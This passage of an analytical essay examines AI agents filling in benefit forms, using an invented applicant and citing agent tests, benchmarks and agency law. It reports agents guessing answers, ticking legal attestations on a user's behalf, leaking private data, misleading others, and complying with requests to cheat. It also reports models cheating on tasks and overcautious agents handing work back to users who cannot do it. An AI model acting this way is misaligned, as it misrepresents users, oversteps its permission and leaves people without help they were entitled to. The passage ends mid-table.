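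Supporters of a wider role can also point out that if Ruth has to come back for every upload and status check, she is still managing the case and may drop it in a busy week. They could add that it seems unfair to forbid software from helping her prepare and send the form when a neighbour may lawfully do so. The White House took a similar line in its March 2026 policy framework, quoted by Propel, when it told states not to "unduly burden" people's use of AI for things they could lawfully do without it.

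But an agent that misreads the income box can spoil thousands of forms in a week, whereas a neighbour who misreads it spoils only one. The states that received Intuit's faxes had this problem on a smaller scale. Institutions therefore have good reason to want to know which applications came through an agent, so that they can trace a common fault. The risk is a weaker reason to stop agents from sending forms at all, since it applies just as much when an agent drafts answers for thousands of people to copy out.

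It is probably most reasonable to widen the agent's role step by step. From the start, Ruth could give it standing permission to check the status of her case, rebook an interview or resend a document she has already approved. Mistakes in these tasks do little harm, and she can usually correct them. For her income and her declaration, the agent should remain an assister. A company that wants its agent to do more with those could first accept liability for the agent's errors and publish how often they occur.

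### Developers' rules on acting and asking

The companies that train the models have also written rules about when an agent should go ahead and when it should check with the user. OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that as models take more consequential actions, it wants them to use good judgement where their instructions run out while staying faithful to what people intend. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves and to control side effects carefully. If Ruth writes "renew my Medicaid", the agent can assume she wants it to look for her pay slips, but not that she wants it to email her former boss about the missing one.

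Under the changes described in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants its model to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or when it finds an opportunity they might want. If a request is unclear, it should cover the likely meanings where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It may not get around a restriction by passing the task to another agent.

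OpenAI says the model may anticipate what a user would choose but must not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". An agent filling in Ruth's income box might correctly predict that she would accept an average of her last three pay slips. It should still show her the figure and let her decide whether to accept it.

The revision also lets users switch off the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. That rule used to have the highest level of authority, which users can't override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. For routine work, the change suits people who don't want a message about every status check. It would be riskier for someone who turned off the messages and then asked the agent to tidy up their accounts.

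In an earlier version of its Model Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave useful advice on limiting the harm from mistakes, including expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. On Ruth's form, the agent could mark the two or three answers it is least sure of. But users can't assume that models will follow any of these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

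Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic relies less on rules and more on character and virtue. But in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic also says Claude should look for ways to ask the person a question and keep working in the meantime, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. An agent following this approach would message Ruth about her tips and keep collecting pay slips until she replied.

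Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house AI models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The 37-page code is due to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft ranks human control above finishing a task and wants a model to fail rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

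Suppose the state's website requires a pay slip from the closed restaurant before the agent can continue. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent shouldn't upload another document under a false label to get past the page. Stopping there is right, but it helps Ruth only if the agent tells her straight away. If it stops on 10 March and she finds out on 2 April, she may already have lost her cover.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent, which sends emails and manages files for office workers, shows each action in the conversation and needs the user's explicit approval for sensitive ones, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, a separate set of terms for customers, forbids applications from acting without appropriate human oversight where they could seriously affect someone's legal or financial position, as it seems they could in a benefits renewal.

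Someone still has to decide which actions count as sensitive under these rules. The most dangerous step on Ruth's form is stating her income, but a developer might think of payments and deletions instead, because those look dangerous in any setting. It is more important for an agent to ask Ruth's permission before stating her income than before spending $5.

### Dependence, ignorance and unequal access

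Even an agent that asks at the right moments might leave Ruth worse off in the long run. If it handles the March renewal, she won't learn how to do the one in September, and after a few years she may be unable to manage without the agent. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's stated value of human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

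But people depend on accountants and mechanics without much harm, and few would choose to practise Medicaid renewals. Anthropic's constitution similarly treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. Ruth would arguably use her agency better by spending the evening on something she cares about.

Dependence becomes harmful when Ruth can't change helpers. Propel reports that the end of Benefit Assist left countless families uninformed. A company might also raise its price or close Ruth's account a week before her deadline. She needs her own login to the state's website, a copy of every form the agent sends and a list of upcoming dates, all kept outside the assistant. With those, she or an adviser at a clinic could take over in September by starting from the March form.

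Delegating the form could also leave Ruth unfamiliar with her own case. A caseworker may ring to ask why her income fell in February, and if she doesn't know what figure the agent gave, her hesitation could look like dishonesty. Filling in the form herself would at least have made her look at the figures.

People who fill out their own forms often don't understand them either, as Pamela Herd's trouble with Medicaid suggests, so an agent should be compared with a tired person guessing at what "current" means. An agent could leave Ruth better informed than that person by giving her half a page that shows the income it stated, how it calculated it and what happens next. Propel points out that modern SNAP forms contain many questions that don't affect eligibility, and that users may reasonably want to skip these. Leaving them out of the review would help Ruth concentrate on the answers that matter.

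She would also learn more, and probably catch more errors, if the agent asked what she earned in February before showing her its own figure. Once she has seen a plausible number, she may agree with it without checking. The question takes her a minute, and if the two figures differ, she can resolve the difference before the form goes in.

The objection about unequal access is harder to answer. If better agents cost more, richer people will have fewer errors on their forms. Suppose that in the invented example the agent with a 10% error rate needs a subscription, and the one with a 30% error rate is free. Leaving the subscription price aside, the better agent is worth $120 more per form to a user who doesn't check the work, but only $24 more to one who does. Careful review makes up for much of the free agent's higher error rate, but it takes time and some confidence with forms, and people who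 can't afford the better agent may be short of both.

Paperwork already weighs most on people with few resources, though, and Ad Hoc notes that some people turn to human "expeditors" to deal with agencies for them. A free agent that is merely decent could reduce that inequality, even if a better one exists. Whether one person's better agent hurts other applicants also depends on what they are applying for. Everyone who qualifies for Medicaid can have it, so Ruth's better form doesn't take coverage away from anybody else. But if a grant fund closes when the money runs out, someone with a faster agent may get money that would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

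Denying Ruth an agent would do little for people who can't afford one. Governments and charities could do more for them by paying for good agents at benefits clinics and libraries, with staff to help check the results.

### Handing work back to people who cannot do it

An assistant can also fail people by doing too little. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Walter has the same form to return, but his eyesight is poor and he has always struggled with official letters. His assistant explains the rules correctly and advises him to contact the local office, but it offers no further help, and Walter doesn't send the form.

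The formula can show what this caution costs him. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Walter has a 50% chance of losing $600 if the assistant leaves the form to him, mostly because he would give up. He wouldn't have spent three hours on it, so the agent saves him no time. Even unchecked, the agent that errs 30% of the time would leave him $120 better off on average, though it would leave Ruth $87 worse off. If he can do the half-hour review and catch 80% of the errors, his average gain rises to $256.50. A rule that always returned the form to the user would deny Walter these gains, although it would protect Ruth from a bad agent.

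Walter may still be able to review the answers if the agent reads them aloud, one at a time, and lets him correct them by voice. If he still can't follow what he would be declaring, he needs someone he trusts who has the authority to act for him. The assistant can help find that person and, with Walter's permission, send them the papers, but it can't take their place.

An assistant that asks for approval twenty times during one form hands much of the work back to the user, who will soon start pressing "yes" without reading. The user then catches a smaller share of the errors, so the extra requests can make the form less accurate. It is better for the assistant to stop only for legal text, figures that affect eligibility and steps that the institution won't reverse.

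Companies may have a reason to prefer too much caution. If an agent sends a wrong form, the user can complain and perhaps sue, but if Walter gives up after reading correct advice, the company may never hear about it. If a developer counts only the errors on submitted forms, its agent will look safer when it submits fewer. The developer should also count how many people who asked for help with a form got it in on time.

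## Filling in an application form

Ruth's renewal form arrives partly completed, but a new application starts blank. Suppose she learns, while sorting out her Medicaid, that she may also qualify for SNAP, and asks her assistant to help her apply. The assistant has to find the right form, list the required facts, gather documents, match the facts to the questions, mark what it doesn't know, show Ruth the answers that matter, send the form and keep proof that it was sent. Agents tend to fail differently at each step, and some failures stay hidden until the state writes to her weeks later.

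### Propel's test of two agents

Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, from April 2026, describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork on the online applications in California and Florida. The testers used new accounts on the top plans, with memory and personalisation switched off. Their first prompt was: "Apply for food stamps for me." In the second, they added the name, address, date of birth, phone number, email, rent, income, living situation and bank balance of an invented applicant, Jane Smith, and told the agents to fill in the application but not submit it. Smith was single, lived alone, had no job or income, and paid $1,000 a month in rent from her savings.

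ChatGPT started work on the short prompt at once, then paused to ask whether the user wanted to sign in. Claude declined to apply for her but agreed to help her fill in the application so she could apply herself. Neither agent completed an application within an hour without a tester stepping in. ChatGPT was slow and kept repeating the same steps after clicking in the wrong places. Claude got stuck on a drop-down menu for choosing a state, then froze the page by running its own code there to get past the menu.

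Propel describes the test as exploratory rather than a proper, reproducible evaluation. The test covered two products, two states and one invented applicant with about the simplest household possible, so it shows what kinds of mistakes agents make but not how often. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### Finding the form and listing what it asks for

The first danger is that the agent might fill in the wrong form, such as an old version or one on a look-alike website. Both agents avoided this by finding the official sites, BenefitsCal in California and MyACCESS in Florida, though neither site uses the phrase "food stamps". But Claude had first landed on GetCalFresh.org and did not take account of its move to BenefitsCal. Although this mistake would not spoil the form, it could send Ruth to the wrong site a month later to look for her case, so her assistant should tell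 her the site's address and which agency runs it.

A SNAP application is legally valid with only a name, an address and a signature. The state needs more information to make a decision, but receiving the application sets the filing date and starts the 30-day limit for processing it. Both agents followed the websites' advice and continued to the full form. That's usually sensible, though someone missing a document might do better to send the short version tonight and the rest tomorrow. An assistant that only tries to complete the full form won't offer Ruth that choice.

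Before filling in anything, the assistant should read the form to the end and list what it needs. An agent that starts at the first box may discover on page nine that it needs a document Ruth keeps at her mother's house. She then gets an interruption in the middle of her shift, and the website may log the agent out while it waits. (Claude warned Propel's testers about a 15-minute timeout when they asked for a break.)

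Nava and the non-profit Amplifi developed a form-filling assistant for caseworkers in Riverside County, California, with $1.5 million from Google, and changed it to deal with this problem. About a dozen staff at the county's Children and Families Commission were using it in the second phase of the pilot, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery*. The assistant now scans the form and tells the caseworker what is missing before it fills in any boxes, which Nava calls an "upfront gap analysis". The caseworker and client can start looking for a missing medical record, for example, while they are still in the same room. Ruth's assistant could likewise send her five questions in one message, rather than one at a time through the evening.

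### Gathering documents and matching facts to questions

In Riverside, the caseworker gives the assistant a client's name and the web address of the application, and the assistant searches the county's case-management system and other databases for matching data. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* explains that the aim is for clients to have to tell their story only once. Ruth's assistant searches her inbox instead, where old and new pay slips are mixed together.

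An agent may attach a document without reading it, or read it and fail to attach it. Propel's testers saw both when they gave the agents a screenshot of a bank statement whose balance didn't match the one in the application. ChatGPT uploaded the screenshot without mentioning the mismatch. Claude pointed out the mismatch but couldn't upload the file. If Ruth's assistant behaved like ChatGPT, she might first hear of the mismatch from a caseworker. Applicants can also find out late that papers are missing. Guarino gives a forgotten signature and an outstanding pay slip as examples of the small problems that people have to fix to get interrupted SNAP payments back.

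When the assistant matches facts to questions, the hardest mistake to notice is a true fact from the wrong period. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their own errors, includes a task of finding the wage on the most recent year's tax return. The agent reached a page that listed the returns for 2024 and 2023, opened the one for 2023 and never went back. Any wage it copied from there would have been genuine but from the wrong year. Ruth's assistant could make the same mistake with a pay slip from the restaurant that closed. It should record the source document and the dates it covers beside each answer, so that Ruth can spot a January figure in a box about March.

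Agents can also mishandle facts the user has given them. Jane Smith's phone number had eleven digits because of a typing error. ChatGPT didn't notice and entered the first ten. Claude entered the same ten, even though it had said exactly what was wrong with the number. A caseworker who rang that number to arrange an interview would probably not have reached her. Claude also contradicted itself over her marital status, although the prompt said she was single and both forms offered "Single" as an answer.

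The agents handled Jane's address better. ChatGPT asked the user to confirm the unit number, and both agents worked out the zip code, which the prompt had left out. An agent can safely fill in a zip code because it follows from the rest of the address, but only Jane could have said which digit of her eleven-digit phone number was wrong.

### Marking what is unknown

When the prompt didn't contain an answer, both agents usually guessed. Propel thought many of the guesses were statistically reasonable, but objected to guesses about anything that affects eligibility or the size of the benefit. The answers were stranger when the form asked for a Social Security number. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one and would provide it later, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one and was still waiting. Propel thinks the agents had conflicting instructions to finish the job and to avoid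 handling sensitive data.

Both agents also chose paperless notices for Ruth, ChatGPT because it was the eco-friendly option and Claude because it took "paperless" to mean email alerts. If she relies on the post, she could miss an interview as a result. Both also ticked a box to confirm that the applicant had read a legal statement, which is a legal and moral problem as well as a mistake.

A guess is worse than a blank because Ruth or a caseworker will probably ask about an empty box but has no reason to ask about a guessed "no". The assistant should leave the box empty, put the question on a list for Ruth and, if she doesn't know either, tell the state that the answer is unknown wherever the form allows it.

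An agent can also look where it shouldn't when a fact is missing. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. Each form asked for something the user had not supplied but the agent could find in other files or accounts. The agents often retrieved it, then submitted other private details they had found while searching. Some of these details belonged to other people, such as travelling companions and family members. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%.

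The websites in that experiment also included wording that encouraged agents to enter more information than the task needed, so agents might disclose less on an ordinary government form. But Ruth's SNAP form includes a question about who lives with her. If she has a flatmate, her assistant might take the flatmate's date of birth from an old lease in her inbox without asking either of them.

Telling the agents to use only authorised sources helped somewhat, but they still disclosed too much in 77% of the tasks they completed, and they completed only 30% of them all. Cheong and colleagues had more success with a check on every field just before submission, which removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the completion rate any further. This check would suit Ruth's form well, because the software only has to determine whether she supplied each answer or allowed the assistant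 to look for it.

Developers can also train agents to ask. *Fara-1.5* (2026) presents a run in which a simulated user gave an agent ratings for a feedback form and permission to submit it, but left out a required comment. The agent entered the ratings and asked what the comment should be. It then copied the reply word for word and submitted the form without asking for permission again. A single run can't show how reliably the agent does this, but Ruth needs the same behavior. That includes submitting without a second request for permission, which would only have delayed the form.

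Models also explain SNAP better when they can ask follow-up questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on 459 scenarios that policy experts checked. Models that could ask questions scored about 24.5 percentage points higher than models that had to answer straight away, while web search added only about 4.5 points. The best score rose from 68.1% in the original June study to 76.9% by 12 October, achieved by Claude Opus 5. These models are newer than the ones used in Propel's test, but the benchmark covers questions about SNAP rather than filling in the forms. The models still struggled with questions that depend on local office practice, such as how to rebook a missed interview.

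### How often agents get a whole form right

In 2025 tests, AI models often chose the right answer for a form but failed to put it in the right box. *FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 25 web forms, including loan applications and health insurance claims. On whole forms, the best model scored 72.7% for choosing the right values and 1.1% for clicking in the right places. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness on printable forms. Claude 4 filled in 4.5% of fields correctly by itself and 23.0% with a separate tool that located the boxes. The car-loan forms were especially hard because they had nearly 89 fields to a page, and an answer that missed its box often landed in another, making both wrong.

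By 2026 agents could navigate real websites but seldom completed tasks on them. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, such as applying for jobs and booking appointments, and blocked the final request so that nothing was submitted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing a third of the tasks at an average cost of $7.51 each. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch et al., 2026) tested agents on copies of the systems that American hospital staff use to request insurers' approval and appeal against refusals. It counted a task as complete only if the agent got every part right, because a small omission can invalidate a submission.

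| Benchmark | Task | Best result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fill in web forms from a document or description | 72.7% for values, 1.1% for clicks | Live websites; language models wrote most of the applicants' details |
| Toles and colleagues | Fill in printable forms | 23.0% of fields | Fields that should stay blank |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complete everyday tasks on live sites | 33.3% of tasks | Compulsory phone codes, identity checks and some payments |
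| Bedi and colleagues | Handle insurance approvals, appeals and equipment orders | 36.3% of tasks | CAPTCHAs, extra log-in checks and timeouts |

Most of these omissions make the tests easier than Ruth's application, which may well involve a code sent to her phone. For forms, the most important omission is the scoring of fields that should stay blank. If a benchmark ignores these fields, an agent can fill them all with guesses without losing a point. *CRAFT* (2026), which concerns forms in spreadsheets, does better by counting a form as correct only if every field is right, including those that should be blank. On one set of forms, it also measures separately whether the software fills in too much or too little.

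Some of the scores are probably too low as well. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. Even if the same share of the failures in ClawBench were really successes, the best model would have completed only about 43% of the tasks. Human reviewers who checked that model's runs put its score at 34.6%. Successors to the models in the table may do considerably better. Agents also seem to improve a lot with practice on particular systems. Bedi and colleagues trained an open-source model on just 100 of their tasks, and it beat the best commercial agent by 14 points on tasks it had not seen.

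Part of the gap between knowing the answers and completing the form comes from small error rates adding up across many fields. Suppose Ruth's SNAP application has 60 fields, the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time, and a mistake in one field doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, so the assistant would make at least one mistake on about 70% of such applications.

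But mistakes on real forms tend to come in groups. If the assistant opens the wrong pay slip, it will probably get Ruth's employer, hours and wages wrong. Suppose the 60 fields fell into 20 groups of three, and each group was either entirely right or entirely wrong. About 67% of forms would then have no mistakes, but each of the others would have at least three.

Results on the hospital benchmark suggest that mistakes do group together in this way. Its tasks had between 12 and 13 parts on average, and no agent got more than 82.8% of the parts right. If mistakes were independent, an agent that good would complete a task of average length about 9% of the time, yet the best agent completed 36.3% of the tasks. Part of the difference is because some tasks were shorter than average. So if Ruth finds one wrong answer, she should look closely at any others that came from the same document.

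### Showing the user what matters

Suppose only 15 of the 60 fields affect whether Ruth qualifies or how much she receives, such as her income, her rent and who lives with her. The chance that the assistant gets all 15 right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. It would make a mistake in at least one of them on about 26% of forms, which puts it close to the worse of the two agents in the invented example about her Medicaid renewal.

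If Ruth checks those 15 answers and catches four errors in five, the error rate per field falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that all 15 are right rises to about 94%. If she spreads the same attention over all 60 fields and catches only half of the errors, the chance that the 15 that matter are all right is about 86%. A shorter review can therefore make the important answers more accurate, provided the assistant has picked the right fields. Those should include her phone number. It doesn't affect whether she qualifies, but if it is wrong, she could miss a call about her interview and lose the benefit.

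The Riverside tool flags the fields it has filled in and explains its choice of data, which encourages caseworkers to check its answers. It also lists any fields it couldn't complete. The caseworker can correct every answer and has to approve the application before it is submitted. Nava hid the running display of what the software was doing because staff said it distracted them from the client.

Staff who tried the tool told Nava that it saved them significant time, and one said it left more time to talk with families. Nava has since completed the pilot and presented the results in August (Nava, 2026). The two Route Fifty articles report what staff and developers said about the tool, but neither gives an error rate or compares using the tool with filling in the forms by hand. The pilot therefore provides some evidence that caseworkers will accept this kind of help, but weaker evidence that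 it makes applications more accurate.

Ruth is also in a harder position than the caseworkers. A caseworker has seen hundreds of these forms and can ask the client about an odd answer on the spot. Ruth knows her own life better than any database, but a flag that reads "gross income, source: pay slip" won't help her if she doesn't know what "gross" means. The assistant could instead show her a sentence: "I told the state that you earned $1,840 in February before tax, including $310 in tips."

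### Sending the form and keeping proof

The agent may still fail to send the form, or send it without checking that it arrived. Zhang and colleagues found that agents sometimes stopped just before the final step. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found agents unreliable on tasks that depend on confirming that a file has been saved or exported. If Ruth's form doesn't arrive, she will hear nothing from the state, and for several weeks she won't be able to tell this from an ordinary delay.

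An application can go wrong after it leaves the software. Some of the SNAP applications faxed by TurboTax's Benefit Assist feature contained only symbols. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) strongly encouraged states to contact applicants whose forms they couldn't process, but a page of symbols presumably gave the state no name or address. The family could have learned of the failure only from Intuit or by ringing the state.

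Readable faxes caused a different problem, because the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, told states they had to process any application with a name, an address and a signature, even if the applicant had drawn the signature with a mouse or a finger. The agency also said it had no power to make Intuit change or stop the service. Counties in North Carolina received more than 12,000 of these faxes in 2015, according to North Carolina DHHS's *Social Services Monthly Updates* (2016).

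Some of that work was wasted. North Carolina DHHS's *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter to county directors, says that Benefit Assist appeared to be giving people the wrong benefit amounts. Early feedback suggested that households already receiving SNAP were reapplying in the hope of getting the larger amount it showed them. Benefit Assist should have first asked whether they already received SNAP, because reapplying could not have gained them anything, however well the form was filled in.

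Intuit shut down Benefit Assist in January 2015 but had brought it back in North Carolina by 6 February, as a link to the state's own website, and kept it running until May 2016. The link saved people much less work than the fax had, because they had to fill in the state's form themselves. But their answers went directly into the state's system, so they could no longer be lost in a garbled fax.

An agent that fills in the state's online form for Ruth can offer her the benefits of both versions, if it stays until the website confirms that the application has arrived. It should save the confirmation number, the date and time, every answer as sent and a copy of each attachment. It can then check on the case, which Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* lists as an intended function of the Riverside tool. The date matters most because the state's 30 days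 run from it. If Ruth has heard nothing by day 31 and the office tells her it has no application from her, the saved confirmation will help her hold the state to her original filing date. Without it, she may have to apply again and wait another 30 days.

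## Making statements in the user's name

The confirmation that Ruth's assistant saves is also a record of everything the assistant told the state in her name. If it lists the wrong income or tips, the caseworker will ask Ruth about the error, even if nobody meant to lie.

### Six ways to misrepresent someone

An assistant can misrepresent Ruth by getting the facts of her case wrong or by claiming that she said or signed something she didn't.

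| Kind | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Supplies an answer it has no evidence for | It can't find the date Ruth started her new job, so it enters 1 October |
| Favourable guess | Picks whichever plausible answer helps the claim | It puts her unrecorded tips at $100, the least a waitress might earn |
| Exaggerated claim | Stretches something true | Ruth once skipped a prescription to save money, and a letter says she "regularly goes without medicine" |
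| Material omission | Leaves out a required fact that could change the decision | It lists her restaurant wages but not the $200 a month she earns from cleaning |
| Attestation never made | Signs or ticks a declaration for her | It accepts "I declare under penalty of perjury" while she is at work |
| Posing as the user | Lets an official believe they are dealing with her | It answers a caseworker's chat message with "Yes, this is Ruth" |

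Submitting an attestation that Ruth never made is a misrepresentation, even if every figure on the form is right. Guessing a figure in her favour is also different from openly giving an estimate. If Ruth says her tips come to about $300 and the form accepts estimates, the assistant can enter $300 and note where the figure came from. But if it enters $100 because a lower income is safer for her claim, it has made a choice that she doesn't know about and couldn't defend.

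Omissions are harder to judge because nobody has to volunteer everything. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which describes training agents to choose what to reveal on a user's behalf, sets aside cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals on an immigration form. It otherwise calls the boundary between strategic ambiguity and deceptive misrepresentation an open question in ethics and law. The question is easier for official forms. If the form asks for a fact, or the rules oblige Ruth to report it, leaving it out misrepresents her. She doesn't have to mention other facts, such as a quarrel with her old boss.

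Agents can mislead others without being told to. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated office in which agents divided up work for four employees. Two privately wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. Another agent kept asking for reasons. The agents could have declined to explain, or given in. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 pursued the private preference, and 107 of those either made false claims about skills and schedules or presented some other true consideration as their real reason. The researchers designed the scenario so that an agent couldn't be honest, discreet and successful at once, so agents filling in benefit forms should mislead others much less often.

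The true but misleading reasons matter most for Ruth, because a check of each fact would miss them. Suppose the state asks why her form is late. The restaurant did close without sending her last pay slip, but the form is late because it sat on her kitchen table for three weeks. If her assistant mentions only the restaurant, it misleads the state without saying anything false. Asking the same model whether its answer is honest may not help much either. Taraz and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged the evidence against their claims and still concluded that the claims weren't false.

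### When someone else's words bind the user

Lawyers would call Ruth the principal, and a person or company that acts for her an agent. Suppose her sister Dana is handling the renewal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law, describes three ways Dana's words can bind Ruth.

Dana has actual authority to take a step if she reasonably believes, from what Ruth has said or done, that Ruth wants her to take it. If Ruth asks her to send the form, she may do whatever sending it requires. She may not withdraw Ruth's SNAP application because it seems like too much trouble.

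Apparent authority depends on what the state reasonably believes because of something Ruth did. Suppose Ruth told her caseworker in January that Dana handles her paperwork, then privately asked Dana not to discuss Ruth's income. If Dana discusses it anyway, the state may still be able to hold Ruth to what Dana said. Dana couldn't have created this authority just by saying she had it.

Ratification is approval given after the act. If Dana sends a form for Ruth without asking, and Ruth accepts the result knowing what the form says, Ruth has adopted the whole form, including any parts that don't help her. She isn't bound in this way if she doesn't realise that she is missing important facts, but she may be if she knows she hasn't looked and accepts the result anyway.

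These rules fit software less well. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent. On that view the form is Ruth's own statement, much as if she had typed it, and she may find it harder to argue that the assistant went beyond her instructions than to argue that Dana did. But most tools don't decide what amount to report for someone's tips, and courts may still borrow from agency law and ask what Ruth permitted and what the state could reasonably believe. If the assistant works through her login, the state has good reason to think the words are hers.

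Agency law also gives agents duties, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on several of them. The models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user who set limits and sometimes tightened them partway through. They could use a turn to ask for approval, but 48% of the agreements they reached still broke at least one duty, for example by revealing the user's limit or accepting terms without the required approval. Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning and didn't test the strongest commercial models. The result is still a reason not to judge Ruth's assistant only by whether it submitted the form.

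### Who answers for a false form

The consequences of a false statement depend on the form, and above all on what the person knew.

| Form | Honest or careless mistake | Deliberate falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP application | The state can reclaim overpaid benefits | Repayment, a one-year ban for a first offence and possible prosecution |
| US income tax return | Unpaid tax and interest, often with a 20% penalty if the taxpayer was careless | A penalty of 75% of the underpayment due to fraud, and possible prosecution |
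| Application for consumer insurance in the UK | Nothing if the customer took reasonable care; if not, the insurer may reduce a payout or change the terms | The insurer can cancel the policy and refuse all claims |

Rules like these are awkward to apply when an assistant invents an answer. If it makes up Ruth's start date and she believes the form is correct, she hasn't lied. But she may still have to repay money, and an investigator who sees only a false answer above her signature may suspect her of fraud. Her best protection is a record of what she told the assistant and which answers it supplied on its own.

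The closest existing cases involve tax software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his software, because the software is only as good as the information entered into it. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), a small case that sets no precedent, the court excused a man who had made an isolated entry error in good faith. Both men entered their own information. The reasoning in *Bunney* applies less well to an agent that searches Ruth's inbox and chooses the figures itself, though a court could still find that she chose to rely on the agent and should have checked its work.

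Courts also haven't settled whether Ruth "knows" what her assistant has read. The law usually treats a principal as knowing the important facts that a human agent learns while doing the job. If the assistant opened a pay slip showing a higher wage and ignored it, applying that rule strictly would make Ruth look dishonest about something she never saw. It seems fairer to ask what she herself knew, and whether she had reason to distrust the assistant.

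The position of the assistant's maker is no clearer. A company that charges for completing tax returns begins to resemble a paid preparer, who can face separate penalties, but a company that sells a general assistant may say that it only supplied a tool. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post about tests against European law, describes a similar gap in business use. It argues that AI providers prohibit illegal uses but rely on the businesses that deploy their models to prevent them, and that those businesses can't make a model comply by instructing it. Ruth is in a weaker position than those businesses because she has no lawyers and can't test the agent before using it.

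### What people ask machines to do

Users sometimes want an assistant to make a false statement for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the simplest, participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result for a payment of one cent per spot, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

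| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported for themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train it on | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were much the same when participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that vaguer instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can get a dishonest result without asking for it explicitly. The 15% figure needs some care, since anyone who set the dial even one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents. Still, an assistant that asks Ruth whether to "maximise your benefit" gives her something very like that dial, so it would be better to ask what she earned.

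In later experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions for both human agents and language models. About a quarter asked for some cheating on the die rolls, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from the models than from people. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such requests on the die rolls.

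The models complied less often when the task involved tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Participants also intended to declare slightly less through a machine (82.9% of their income) than through a person (85.0%). A difference of two percentage points would add up to a lot of money across a whole tax system.

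Warnings helped, but mostly when they were specific. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had less effect than ending the user's request with a ban on misreporting the die rolls. A company can't easily write such a ban for every question on every form.

All four models are now old. Later tests suggest that some developers have made large improvements, but none of these tests repeats the die-roll or tax experiments. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked cheating on coding tasks across 44 model versions. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, cheated in 80% of its runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both released in September, never did. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 96.7% of its runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released about two months later, did not cheat in any.

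A model that hasn't cheated on one kind of task may still cheat on another. *CheatBench* (2026) tested recent models on ten kinds of work, including maths, writing and chess, and found a lot of cheating that nobody had asked for.

| Model | Average cheating score | After adding "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
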